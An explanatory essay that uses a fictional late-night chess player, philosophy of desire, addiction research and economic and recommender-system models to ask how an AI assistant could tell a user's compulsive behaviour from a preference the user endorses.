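# How an AI assistant could tell compulsion from endorsed preference: the behavioral evidence

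## The question and the ideas it needs

A compulsion is a desire that keeps moving a person to act even though they do not endorse it and have impaired control over it. An endorsed preference is one the person approves of on reflection, however strong it is or unwise it looks to others. Either can lead someone to repeat the same activity night after night, and an observer who sees only the activity often cannot tell which is the cause. Philosophers have treated the difference mainly as a problem about free will, and psychiatrists as a problem about addiction. It now also concerns the people who build AI assistants, because an assistant that talks with the same user for months accumulates a partial record of what the user does and what they say about it.

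Mara, an invented user, plays online chess for about three hours a night. Often after midnight, she pastes a finished game into an assistant and asks where she went wrong. Perhaps chess is the best part of her day. She is improving, she looks forward to playing from lunchtime, and she would defend the three hours to anyone. Or perhaps she has intended to play only one game every night since spring, and she asks for the analysis partly because it gives her a reason to stay up. Her message to the assistant could be identical in both cases.

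Developers already give their models instructions that apply differently in the two cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to have, asks Claude to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview" and to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Under its standard, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may have no wish to learn to write it, in which case depending on Claude for code is fine. The standard favors plain help with the endgame for the Mara who loves chess, but might favor also mentioning the time to the Mara who cannot stop. To apply it, Claude needs some way to tell which Mara has written.

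### Frankfurt's three addicts

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the standard account of what it is to endorse one's own desires. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as play another game or go to sleep, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want another game. He uses the word "will" only for the first-order desire that moves a person to act. At one in the morning Mara may want both to sleep and to play, and her will is whichever desire she acts on.

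When a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. Other second-order desires are only about having a desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug. Second-order volitions are what matter for Mara, because she may be quite happy to have an itch for chess without wanting it to determine how she spends her evenings.

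Frankfurt's addicts all have the same physical addiction and the same periodic, irresistible desire for the drug. The unwilling addict hates his condition and tries everything he thinks might free him, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he sides with the desire to abstain, which is why he can meaningfully say that he is moved by "a force other than his own". The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would take steps to revive the desire if it began to fade. The wanton (Frankfurt's term for a creature with desires but no second-order volitions) may have conflicting desires and be clever about getting the drug, but he has no preference about which desire wins. Frankfurt counts all animals and young children as wantons, and thinks adults act wantonly some of the time.

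A record of what these three people do about their desire might distinguish them, whereas a record of doses would not. The unwilling addict repeatedly tries to quit, and the willing addict would try to keep the desire alive if it ever weakened. The wanton does neither, and an assistant could easily mistake the absence of such attempts for contentment.

The willing addict also shows that a person can endorse an action he doesn't control. Frankfurt says that this addict's will is not free, since the desire would win whatever he thought of it, but that he still takes the drug "freely and of his own free will". *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017), a defense of Frankfurt's position in the journal *Mind*, says that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over their actions but differ in how far those actions express their selves. So there are two things to find out about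 Mara, whether she could stop playing and whether she endorses it, and evidence on one may be no evidence on the other.

Frankfurt's scheme has some well-known weaknesses that matter to anyone who wants to use it as a test. One is the question of why the second-order desire should be the one that represents the person. Course notes on the paper from Pomona College include an exercise in which students look for someone who would be freer acting on the first-order desire. Mara could be an example. If her parents taught her that games are for children, her wish that she did not love chess may come from their disapproval, and her love of chess may be her own.

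People can also have conflicting second-order desires. Frankfurt grants that these are as subject to ambivalence and self-deception as first-order desires, and that third-order or fourth-order desires are possible in theory. He answers that a person who identifies decisively with one desire settles the matter at every higher level. The moral philosopher Scanlon reread twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles and found that their emphasis moved over time toward this kind of wholehearted identification as an ideal of psychic health. Many people are not wholehearted about how they spend their evenings. If Mara says she loves chess and hates that she loves it, she may have no settled view for an assistant to discover.

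Sometimes people form a view only when someone asks them about it. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and imagines that her frustration takes shape only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in that job. Likewise, an assistant that asks Mara how she feels about the late nights might be helping her form an opinion she did not have before.

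### Compulsion and its neighbors

Compulsion requires both parts of the definition above. Mara acts compulsively if she has decided more than once, with a clear head, that she wants to be asleep by midnight, but at one o'clock is still starting new games and finds she can hardly make herself stop. Whether impaired control ever amounts to having no choice is disputed; Piers Benn, in Philosophy Now's *Can Addicts Help It*, holds that addicts keep at least some control. Mara's chess is an endorsed preference if she has thought about the lost sleep and would make the same choice again. Her doctor may think it a bad choice and can argue with her about it, but that is no reason to think she does not mean it.

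High engagement is heavy, absorbed involvement in an activity without impaired control or the resulting harm. Before a tournament, Mara thinks about openings on the train and plays three hours every evening, but when her sister visits she skips two nights without trouble. People usually endorse an activity they are this absorbed in, but endorsement concerns their attitude toward the activity rather than how they engage in it.

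A habit is behavior that a familiar cue sets off with little thought. Mara starts the dishwasher, sits down in her usual chair, and opens the chess site before she has decided to play. If the site were down, she might read a novel and not mind. She may or may not endorse the habit, and quite possibly has never considered whether she does.

Temptation is a passing pull toward an option that the person judged worse beforehand and will judge worse afterwards. Mara has an interview at eight the next morning and plans to stop playing at ten, but she accepts a rematch and goes to bed at half past eleven feeling silly. Her night closely resembles compulsion because she did what she had decided against. But the behavior didn't persist, and nothing suggests that her self-control is unusually impaired. If an assistant sees a user act against their own judgment only once, it has evidence of temptation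 at most.

### Where the candidate signals come from

Most of the signs an assistant might use have counterparts in psychiatric diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5). *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* (Robinson and Adinoff, 2016) describes the manual as the defining standard for mental health diagnoses in America and increasingly abroad. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases*, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11).

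DSM-5 has eleven criteria for a substance use disorder, and a person who meets two within a year qualifies for the diagnosis. Gambling disorder is the only addiction not involving a substance that the manual includes as a full diagnosis. Internet gaming disorder, the nearest thing to Mara's case, is listed only as a condition for further study, with nine criteria and a proposed threshold of five. ICD-11 does recognize gaming disorder, and the diagnosis requires three features together, along with significant distress or impairment, normally over at least twelve months.

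| Signal | DSM-5, substance use disorder | DSM-5, internet gaming disorder (proposed) | ICD-11, gaming disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts to cut down | Persistent desire or failed efforts to cut down | Failed attempts to control gaming | Impaired control over gaming |
| Self-imposed limits that do not hold | Using more, or for longer, than intended | None | Impaired control, including over when to stop |
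| Stated goals contradicted by behavior | Failing in duties at work, school or home; giving up other activities | Losing interest in other hobbies; risking a relationship, job or studies | Gaming takes priority over other interests and daily activities |
| Regret after use | None | None | None |
| Desire that persists on reflection | None | None | None |
| Escalation | Tolerance | Tolerance | Continuing or escalating despite harm |
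| Criteria outside these signals | Craving; withdrawal; much time spent; use in dangerous situations; use despite social problems; use despite health problems | Preoccupation; withdrawal; continuing despite known problems; deceiving others about it; playing to escape a bad mood | Significant distress or impairment |

Regret and reflective desire come from philosophy and have no counterpart in any of the three lists. This makes sense because clinicians use the lists to find people whose lives are going badly enough to warrant treatment, and for that purpose control and harm matter more than endorsement. The closest item is the "persistent desire" to cut down, which is close to what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire. But Frankfurt's willing addict could qualify for a DSM-5 diagnosis on tolerance and withdrawal alone, without ever wishing to stop. A user can therefore meet the diagnostic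 criteria without acting compulsively in the sense that matters here.

The history of these lists also gives some reason for caution in borrowing from them. Robinson and Adinoff recount that before the manual's third edition, in 1980, American psychiatry largely treated substance problems as symptoms of another underlying disorder. They also argue that industrialization hardened attitudes to heavy drinking, because factories depended on punctual and productive workers. What people consider excessive depends partly on how they think time should be spent. This affects "neglecting other activities" more than "failed attempts to cut down", because somebody has to decide which activities count, whereas the attempts were the user's own. An assistant that counted Mara's chess against her because it earns her nothing would be applying a standard she never agreed to.

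### What an assistant has to go on

In a single conversation, the assistant has the chess game Mara pasted, whatever she wrote with it, and perhaps the time of day. If it stores memories between conversations, it may also have forty earlier requests and a remark from April that she wanted to be in bed by midnight. With access to her calendar and chess account, it could also see a seven o'clock meeting and a full log of when she started and stopped playing.

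Stored memory is biased by when the user writes. Mara messages the assistant on the nights she plays late but not on the nights she closes the laptop at ten, so a memory built from her messages includes only the late nights. The chess log would correct this, but using it would reduce her privacy. Even the log would not show her second-order volitions, which the assistant can learn directly only if she states them.

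Because she can put them into words, an assistant still has an advantage over the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. Brown argues that these systems frustrate users' second-order desires because they depend on uninformative behavioral signals. He reproduces a simplified scoring formula that gives the predicted chance of a "like" a weight of 1, of a comment 3 and of a share 10, and gives expected viewing time a weight of 4. It subtracts from the score for fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. No term represents whether the user wants to be spending the evening this way, so two people with the same clicks and hours would get the same scores, whatever they thought about how they had spent the time.

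The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal indicates compulsion. It is how many times likelier the signal is if the person is acting compulsively than if they are not. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 60 of every 100 compulsive chess players have told an assistant they would stop at midnight and then played on, and that 20 of every 100 other players have done the same. The ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3, so seeing the signal triples the odds that the player is compulsive. The resulting odds also depend on the base rate, which is the share of such users who were compulsive to begin with. A signal that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way, even if it looks striking. A request for analysis after midnight may well be like that. A ratio below 1 is evidence against compulsion, and a cheerful week away from chess would probably have one.

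The figure for "other players" depends on who they are. If they are mostly contented enthusiasts who never set themselves a bedtime, 20 in 100 may be too high. If many of them are ordinary people giving in to temptation during a bad month, the figure could be 50, and the same broken promise would have a ratio of only 1.2.

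## What makes a desire compulsive

A researcher who wanted to replace the made-up 60 and 20 with real figures would first have to separate compulsive chess players from non-compulsive ones, and theorists of addiction disagree about how to do that. They mostly study drugs, but their disagreement also applies to Mara. Depending on which theory is right, an observer should ask whether anything could get her to stop, whether she still enjoys the games, or what else she could be doing with her evenings. One pair of philosophers doubts that there is anything special to look for.

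### Irresistible desire

On the simplest account, a compulsive desire is one the person cannot resist. William James quoted an alcoholic who said he could not help walking past a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, note that James may have made up the quotation, and that real addicts would go around the cannon or wait for a lull. Smokers also resist the desire to light up for the length of a flight.

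The philosopher Hanna Pickard rejects the view that compulsive desires are irresistible, based on how clinicians treat addiction. In *Psychopathology and the Ability to Do Otherwise* (2013), she argues that standard treatment undermines the idea that patients have no alternative. In *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, she says that patients at a service where she worked wrote a contract promising to stop using, had the other members of their group sign it, and carried it around for the week. The contracts helped many patients, though not all, and it is hard to see how they could have helped anyone whose desire was literally irresistible.

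On this account, a compulsive desire is one that no incentive could overcome. Observation could never prove that a desire meets this condition, but seeing someone resist it even once would show that it doesn't. If Mara skips two nights because her sister is visiting, she can resist her desire to play. Impaired control is a much weaker condition, since someone who has it may resist with difficulty on some nights and give in on others.

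### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge (1993) proposed a more specific theory, incentive sensitization, which holds that drugs can sensitize the brain systems that make rewards attractive, so that a person seeks the drug compulsively even while expecting less pleasure from it. They call this motivation "wanting", which cues such as the sight of a syringe can set off, and they call the pleasure of getting the thing "liking". *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) attributes the two to separable brain circuits. The theory covers some facts that pleasure and withdrawal explain poorly. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) points out that people get addicted to cocaine although it causes only weak withdrawal, and that they relapse months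 after withdrawal is over.

Some of the best evidence comes from a rat experiment that Holton and Berridge describe. Cindy Wyvell trained rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, to associate a sound with free sugar. She then infused amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, into the brains of some rats and an inert substance into the brains of the others, the controls. Both groups' facial reactions showed that they liked sugar equally, and without the sound they pressed the lever equally often. When the sound came on, the amphetamine rats pressed more than four times as often as before and over 50% more than the controls, although no sugar was available. The effect ended when the sound did. The rats had learned nothing new about sugar, so Holton and Berridge conclude that the dopamine had increased their wanting directly. In a related experiment, rats that had gone ten days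 without amphetamine after receiving it still pressed twice as often as controls when they heard the sound.

If an addict's desire for a drug never depended on believing the drug to be good, learning that it is bad will not remove the desire. This would explain how an addict can regard a drug as worthless and still take it. Holton and Berridge compare such a desire to an intention, because it leads to action unless self-control stops it. Self-control takes effort and weakens under stress and fatigue, so they think addictive desires are very hard to resist but rarely, if ever, irresistible.

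It is less clear how much of this applies to chess. According to *The Addict in Us all*, only substances that artificially stimulate dopamine can hijack the process by which desires form, and using a website involves no such substance. But the paper also holds that desires to gamble or surf the web can be cut off from what the person thinks would be good. Holton and Berridge agree, and add that such an activity must have been rewarding at first, although people can keep wanting it after they stop liking it. They also mention patients with Parkinson's disease who develop addictive behavior on medication that supplements their dopamine.

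Someone who accepted this account would notice if Mara started a game whenever a notification arrived but told the assistant that the games bored her.

### Impaired choice

Other theorists think that addicts choose much as everyone else does, but with bad results. Gene Heyman, whose work Holton and Berridge discuss, holds that addicts consider only their current options and overlook how using now will affect them later. Each dose can then look like the best choice, even though the whole series leaves them worse off. A related explanation is that addicts discount the future steeply, giving later harms much less weight than immediate pleasure.

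Suppose one more game is worth 3 points to Mara, the lost sleep takes away 5 points the next day, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. At noon both the game and the tiredness are in the future, so she weighs 1.5 against 2.5 and plans to go to bed. At midnight the game is immediate, so she weighs 3 against 2.5 and plays. She breaks her plan every night, even though she responds to both the value of the game and the harm of the lost sleep each time.

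Heyman's evidence includes national surveys in which most addicts had quit by their mid-thirties, often with little help. Holton and Berridge reply that if bad forecasting or fear of withdrawal were the whole explanation, people who had already been through withdrawal should be the least likely to take up the drug, because they know the consequences better than anyone. But they are much more likely to take it up again than people who never used it are to start. This seems a good reason to think that choice theories leave something out, though not that addicts have no choice.

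Pickard also calls drug use in addiction voluntary, meaning flexible and directed at a goal. On her view, use becomes addiction when it goes profoundly against the person's own good and the person persists anyway. People persist for different reasons. One person is medicating a misery, another is in denial about the harm, and a third may have a brain pathology. She also emphasizes alternatives, because people and laboratory animals tend to take a meaningful alternative to drugs when they have one. In a 2026 interview in Die Zeit, *Wer den Social-Media-Konsum einschränken will, braucht einen Ersatz* ("Anyone who wants to limit social media use needs a substitute"), she extends the point to behavior much closer to Mara's. An assistant following Pickard would try to find out what Mara's evenings contain apart from chess, and would have to talk with her about what she values.

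### Strong ordinary appetites

Foddy and Savulescu (2010), in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, deny that addictive desires are a special kind at all. Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, who disagree with them, set out their argument in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Drugs change the brain, but so do sugar, sex and gambling. Drugs act more directly and intensely, but regularly eating sugar is not a brain disease, so the brain changes alone do not show that addiction is one.
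2. People often make choices they know they will regret. That is ordinary weakness of will, and does not show a lack of autonomy.
3. Addicts face great social pressure to say that they are helpless, because the worst thing they could say is that they used drugs for enjoyment. Their reports of compulsion are therefore poor evidence.
4. Addicts respond to reasons. Most give up by 35, and many change their drug use because of events such as a pregnancy.
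5. A neutral observer should not assume that a life devoted to drug pleasures is a bad one and infer from this that the person living it lacks autonomy.

Foddy and Savulescu conclude that addictive desires are "strong, regular appetitive desires". They add that we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying these desires, or whether he acts autonomously in satisfying them.

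Kennett and colleagues accept that a life of pleasure can be an autonomous choice, but they dispute most of the rest of the argument. They argue that if some people feel driven to eat sugar or gamble after they have stopped enjoying it, they are addicted too. The comparison with sugar would then widen the category of addiction without giving any reason to abandon it.

Their reply about weakness of will depends on distinguishing wanting, liking and valuing. A dieter who eats chocolate wants and likes it, but judges that she should not have it. In the severe addictions they have in mind, the person wants the drug but neither likes nor values it, so an appetite for pleasure cannot explain the desire. The desire may also be so strong and persistent that any attempt to resist it eventually fails.

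Kennett and colleagues draw on interviews with 69 people dependent on opioids or alcohol. The interviewers presented themselves as philosophers interested in people's stories, and some participants asked whether they wanted the socially accepted explanation or the real one. Many spoke warmly about pleasure, and one man called his two years on heroin among the best of his life. Some participants had used for pleasure throughout, others had kept going after the pleasure faded, and a few said they had never had any. Kennett and colleagues also point out that social pressure works in both directions, since drug-using friends can resent someone who quits. The interviews make it hard to dismiss all reports of compulsion as excuses. They are weaker evidence that reward had disappeared altogether, because people can be wrong about why they do things, and several participants found their own motives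 mysterious.

The interviews also count against using enjoyment as a test of endorsement. Some people who used drugs for pleasure throughout could see that drugs were spoiling the pleasant life they wanted, but still found they could not stop. If Mara tells the assistant that she had a wonderful time, this is some evidence that she endorses playing, but she too could be unable to stop something that is spoiling the life she wants.

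Foddy and Savulescu's argument is most useful for choosing a starting assumption. Without evidence from Mara herself, an assistant should assume that she plays chess because she wants to. But if she has tried to stop five times, an observer can notice that without judging whether chess is good or bad.

### What incentives show

Whether addicts respond to incentives matters to all of these accounts. In an interview with Winsby, Pickard says that philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism typically understand the power to do otherwise as responsiveness to incentives. Experimenters can test this responsiveness directly.

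In *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (2000), the psychologist Carl Hart and colleagues offered six experienced cocaine smokers a choice between cocaine and a $5 voucher for either money or merchandise. The participants stayed in a hospital and took part in eight sessions. Each session began with a sample of that day's dose (0, 12, 25 or 50 mg) and voucher. The participants then chose between the two five times, making 40 choices each over the study. They chose cocaine more often as the dose rose, and less often when the voucher was for money than for merchandise. HuffPost reports that users in Hart's experiments tended to choose $5 over small doses but cocaine over $5 when the dose was larger. When the alternative was $20, they took the money every time.

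*Development of a translational model to screen medications* describes a similar experiment in which eight people with cocaine use disorder worked for either intravenous cocaine or sums of $0.01, $1 and $3. Their choices shifted systematically with the dose and the amount of money. Results from other studies are less consistent, and in several, larger sums did not reduce how often people chose smoked or injected cocaine.

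Clinics use the same principle in contingency management, a treatment that rewards patients with money, vouchers or privileges for objective evidence that they have abstained. It can greatly reduce cocaine use. Penalties can also work. Holton and Berridge report that airline pilots and anesthesiologists who must pass frequent random drug tests to keep their jobs are remarkably good at quitting drugs. They suggest that such incentives work because the consequence is certain and immediate, whereas someone with a vague worry about their health can always decide that one more dose won't hurt.

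These findings show that the desire for the drug was not irresistible for the people and stakes involved, but they fit the other accounts fairly well. Holton and Berridge can say that a good enough incentive motivates people to exert self-control. Choice theorists can say that the incentive changes which option is best. Kennett and colleagues object that incentives may affect only how an addict pursues the drug. An addict can postpone a dose or find a cheaper supplier without giving up the goal of using. Taking $20 instead of one dose in a hospital is also very different from giving up cocaine.

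Responding to an incentive also doesn't show that the person endorses the desire. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts might both take the $20, the willing one because he can buy more cocaine later and the unwilling one because he is glad of a reason to abstain. In the experiment with $3 payments, the pattern of choices resembled that of rhesus monkeys, which on Frankfurt's view have no second-order volitions. IAI News' *Are addicts truly powerless* describes a man who kills a dog because someone is threatening him with a gun. He responds to an incentive, and says afterwards that he was powerless. He may well think he chose correctly, but he would much rather not have faced a situation where killing the dog was the better option. An addict who drinks to quiet a craving could say something similar.

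Refusing an incentive is just as ambiguous. Mara might refuse an offer of $20 to skip a tournament because she can't bear to stop playing, or because the tournament is worth more to her than $20.

### Control and endorsement

The word "compulsion" combines the question of whether a person can control a desire with the question of whether they endorse it. Frankfurt's willing addict shows that these are separate, since he endorses a desire he cannot control. *Craving and Control (2023)* also distinguishes them, arguing that addicts lack responsibility both because their craving is not properly integrated into them as persons and because they lack enough control over their conduct. For each combination of answers, there is a case that an observer could easily misjudge.

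| | Control largely intact | Control impaired |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorsed** | A contented workaholic who has never tried to work less | The willing addict, who would go on using even if he could stop |
| **Not endorsed** | A controlled but disowned habit, such as a morning game that Mara thinks is silly and skips whenever she has a reason | An anesthesiologist who wants to quit but manages it only when random tests threaten her job |

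Workaholics are hard to classify because their control over how much they work is untested. Griffiths (2013), in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, says that they usually don't want to work less, so there are no failed attempts to observe. He describes their problem as "loss of prudence rather than loss of control", but grants that some might fail if they tried. Those who would fail belong with the willing addict.

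Willing addicts exist outside philosophers' examples. One woman interviewed by Kennett and colleagues described herself as a willing addict and said that an addict was all she had ever wanted to be, though this seemed to have more to do with her status in a drug-dealing family than with the pleasure of using. Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, argues that being an addict can become a valued identity, which gives people a reason to keep using. She cites psychologist Robert West's informal study of smokers who had quit that week. Six months later, half of those who had called themselves ex-smokers were still abstinent, while all of those who had called themselves smokers were smoking again. The labels may have helped cause the outcomes, or people who were finding it easier to quit may have been more likely to call themselves ex-smokers.

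A desire that someone disowns but controls may not show in their behavior. In University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), an online discussion among philosophers, Stephen Kershnar imagines a highly disciplined Spartan who craves heroin as badly as any addict but never takes it. A log of his behavior would be identical to that of a man with no interest in heroin. Mara's chess log would record her morning game but not her opinion of it.

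The anesthesiologist seems in control once the tests begin, so an assistant that met her only then might conclude that she could have stopped whenever she liked.

Where an assistant should look in this table depends on which account of compulsion it uses. If compulsion means irresistible desire, the assistant should look for impaired control, whether or not the person endorses the desire, and it will find almost nobody. Incentive sensitization also concerns the impaired-control column, since a cue can trigger excessive wanting in a person who is happy to have it. Holton and Berridge, and Kennett and colleagues, are chiefly interested in people whose wanting defeats their own judgment. These people belong in the cell where control is impaired and endorsement is missing. Heyman's account also concerns that cell, at least for people who would reject the pattern if they considered it as a whole.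 Pickard would include some willing addicts as well, because she thinks people can be mistaken about their own good. On Foddy and Savulescu's view, the assistant should treat every user as acting on an endorsed preference until it has evidence to the contrary.

If compulsion is unendorsed desire with impaired control, an assistant needs to detect cases like the anesthesiologist's. It has to test for both features, because testing only for impaired control would also flag the willing addict, who endorses the desire, and testing only for lack of endorsement would also flag Mara's morning game, which she can control.

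## Why the amount of use does not settle it

Suppose Mara's chess log shows one game a night in January, three in March and ten by June. The increase may be a loss of control, but according to one economic theory, someone with perfect foresight could have planned all of it in January.

### Rising use as a plan

Becker and Murphy argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) that even strong addictions usually come from a consistent plan to maximize well-being over time. In their model, past use builds up a stock of "consumption capital", which fades at a constant rate. The size of the stock affects how much the person gets out of the activity today. For Mara, the stock might be her skill and knowledge of openings, which make a game in June more rewarding than one in January.

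Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads them to use more of it later. This requires that past use raises the value of a further unit of present use. That is necessary but not sufficient, because a forward-looking consumer also considers what today's use will do to them later, and this cost can grow with the stock. Use reinforces itself only if

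(σ + 2δ) × a > b

where a is how much a larger stock raises the value of one more unit of use, and b is how quickly further additions to the stock become worse for the person as it grows. The other two terms are the rate at which the person discounts the future (σ) and the rate at which the effects of past use wear off (δ). Raising either makes the condition easier to meet, because future costs then count for less today.

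If the effect is strong enough, there is a threshold level of use. Someone who starts above it uses more and more, and someone who starts below it gradually stops, even though both foresee this. Mara could have known in January that she would be playing ten games a night by June, and looked forward to it.

Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction covers jogging, music and religion as well as heroin. An addiction is beneficial if accumulated past use makes later life better and harmful if it makes later life worse, but the condition for rising use is the same in both cases. Unhappiness doesn't rule out a rational addiction either. They point out that people often become addicted after a divorce or a death, and say that such people would be even unhappier without the thing they are addicted to.

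Their notion of rationality is weak enough to include people who ignore the future completely, though Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether such people should be called rational. It also leaves out second-order desires, so a consistent plan is not quite the same as an endorsed preference. But it does imply that Mara's view of how many games she should play is the same at noon and at midnight, which is probably not true if she is acting compulsively.

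Economists have tried to test the theory by checking whether addicts respond to future prices. Someone who expects cigarettes to cost more next year has a reason to smoke less now, so that they are less hooked when the price goes up. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, improved on earlier tests by looking at the months between when a state passed a cigarette tax and when it took effect. They used American birth records, which show how much mothers smoked, and found that smoking fell before the price rose, so smokers do look ahead.

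However, smokers can look ahead and still fail to stick to a plan. Gruber and Köszegi also built a version of the theory in which smokers give extra weight to the present and so keep breaking their own plans. Its predicted responses to prices were so similar to the original's that they could not tell the two versions apart with their data. But the versions have very different implications for welfare. In the original theory, smokers have already taken the harm to themselves into account, so a tax should cover only the harm to others. In the second version, the tax should also reflect the harm to smokers themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at about $30 a pack, 100 times the estimated harm to others. They calculate that even modest inconsistency would justify a tax at least a dollar higher.

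Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020), in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, agree that the standard equation cannot separate the two versions, but they derive a more general one that can test for consistency. Using data on Russian smokers, they could not reject the hypothesis that these smokers were consistent. This is some evidence for Becker and Murphy, though failing to reject a hypothesis is weaker than confirming it, and a result about smokers in general wouldn't show whether any particular smoker is consistent.

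### Equal hours, opposite value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants to make its users happy but sees only what they do. They compare it to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl somewhere else.

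In their model a user goes through a series of items, such as videos, and has two systems for deciding whether to continue. The impulsive system reacts first. If the last item appealed to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective system decides. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective system's preferences as the user's actual preferences. The model has four quantities:

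- v is the average value of an item while the reflective system is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants another.
- p is the chance, after each item, that the impulsive system carries the user on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. During the first, the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective system has had enough, but the user can't leave until the impulsive system loses interest, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These items bring no value, and each costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

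average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising q or p makes visits longer. But raising q increases their value if v is greater than W, whereas raising p reduces it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a game Mara wants to play is worth 2 to her and the sleep she would lose by playing is worth 1. The table shows three versions of her.

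| | Contented | Cannot stop | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance she still wants another game (q) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Average games she wants | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Average games she does not want | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Average games played | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average net value of the evening | +10 | −8 | 0 |

The first Mara gains 10 from her average evening and the second loses 8, although they play for equally long. A more detailed log wouldn't help distinguish them, because the values of q and p are swapped between the first two columns and both chances affect the length of a visit in exactly the same way. A six-game night is as likely for one Mara as for the other, and so is a twenty-game night.

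In the model, the reflective system also decides whether to start, and it can forecast how the visit will go. It would not start an evening with an expected value of −8, so the second Mara must be misjudging her evenings, perhaps because she believes every time that she will stop after one game. The third Mara is the worst case for someone who forecasts correctly. She doesn't want half of her games and only just breaks even.

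A platform that experiments with its content and keeps whatever lengthens visits could be raising either q or p. If it is raising p, visits get longer and worse until they are no longer worth starting, and then the user suddenly quits. But Becker and Murphy also predict that strong addictions end "cold turkey", because when use strongly reinforces itself, a cut in use quickly leads to further cuts. So if Mara deleted her account overnight, an observer could not tell from that which theory was right about her.

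A visit can also be long but of little value without any impulsiveness. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If each of ten videos is worth 1.2 and the alternative to each is worth 1, the series has a net value of 2, while two videos worth 4 each would have a net value of 6. Similarly, an assistant that stretched its analysis of Mara's endgame over ten messages could increase her use while helping her less.

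### Adding ratings to choices

If choices alone cannot separate value from pull, ratings given afterwards might. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) give every item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the item's inherent value to the user, and temptation is its immediate appeal apart from that value. In their model, the user chooses the item with the highest weighted average of the two. The user's later rating of an item depends on another weighted average, which gives more weight to enrichment. Anwar and colleagues justify the extra weight by arguing that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

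In their simulations, enrichment typically gets about 25% of the weight in choices and 75% in ratings, and temptation gets the rest. Suppose that for Mara, an endgame lesson has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a compilation of famous blunders has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. The lesson scores 3.5 when she chooses and 6.5 when she rates, and the compilation scores 6.5 when she chooses and 3.5 when she rates. She watches the blunders but rates the lesson higher, and the system can use this difference to work out which item is tempting and which is enriching.

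The method needs three kinds of data:

- what the platform offered and what the user chose, including when they chose to do something else
- the user's ratings
- an estimate of how enriching the user's other options are, which Anwar and colleagues suggest getting from short surveys

The third is necessary because the same item can be a good or bad recommendation depending on what else the person could be doing. For example, one of the three researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched after four months, then watched it on a 15-hour flight.

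The method depends on its assumption about ratings. If an observer swapped the two labels, so that the lesson was the tempting item, and also assumed that enrichment gets 75% of the weight in choices and 25% in ratings, all four scores would stay the same, but the observer would conclude that the blunders were good for Mara. The method also assumes that users choose items for their own sake, so it would give wrong results for a user who clicks on things to steer future recommendations.

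Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million movie ratings. MovieLens has no record of what users were offered or what they clicked, so the researchers simulated both from the dates of the ratings and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. Their recommender gave the simulated users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks or ratings alone. This shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it is not evidence that they do.

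### Goals and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. But the standard methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from some random variation. That seems reasonable for the drive to work, but applied to Mara at one in the morning, it presupposes that she is choosing what is best for her, which is what the assistant is trying to find out.

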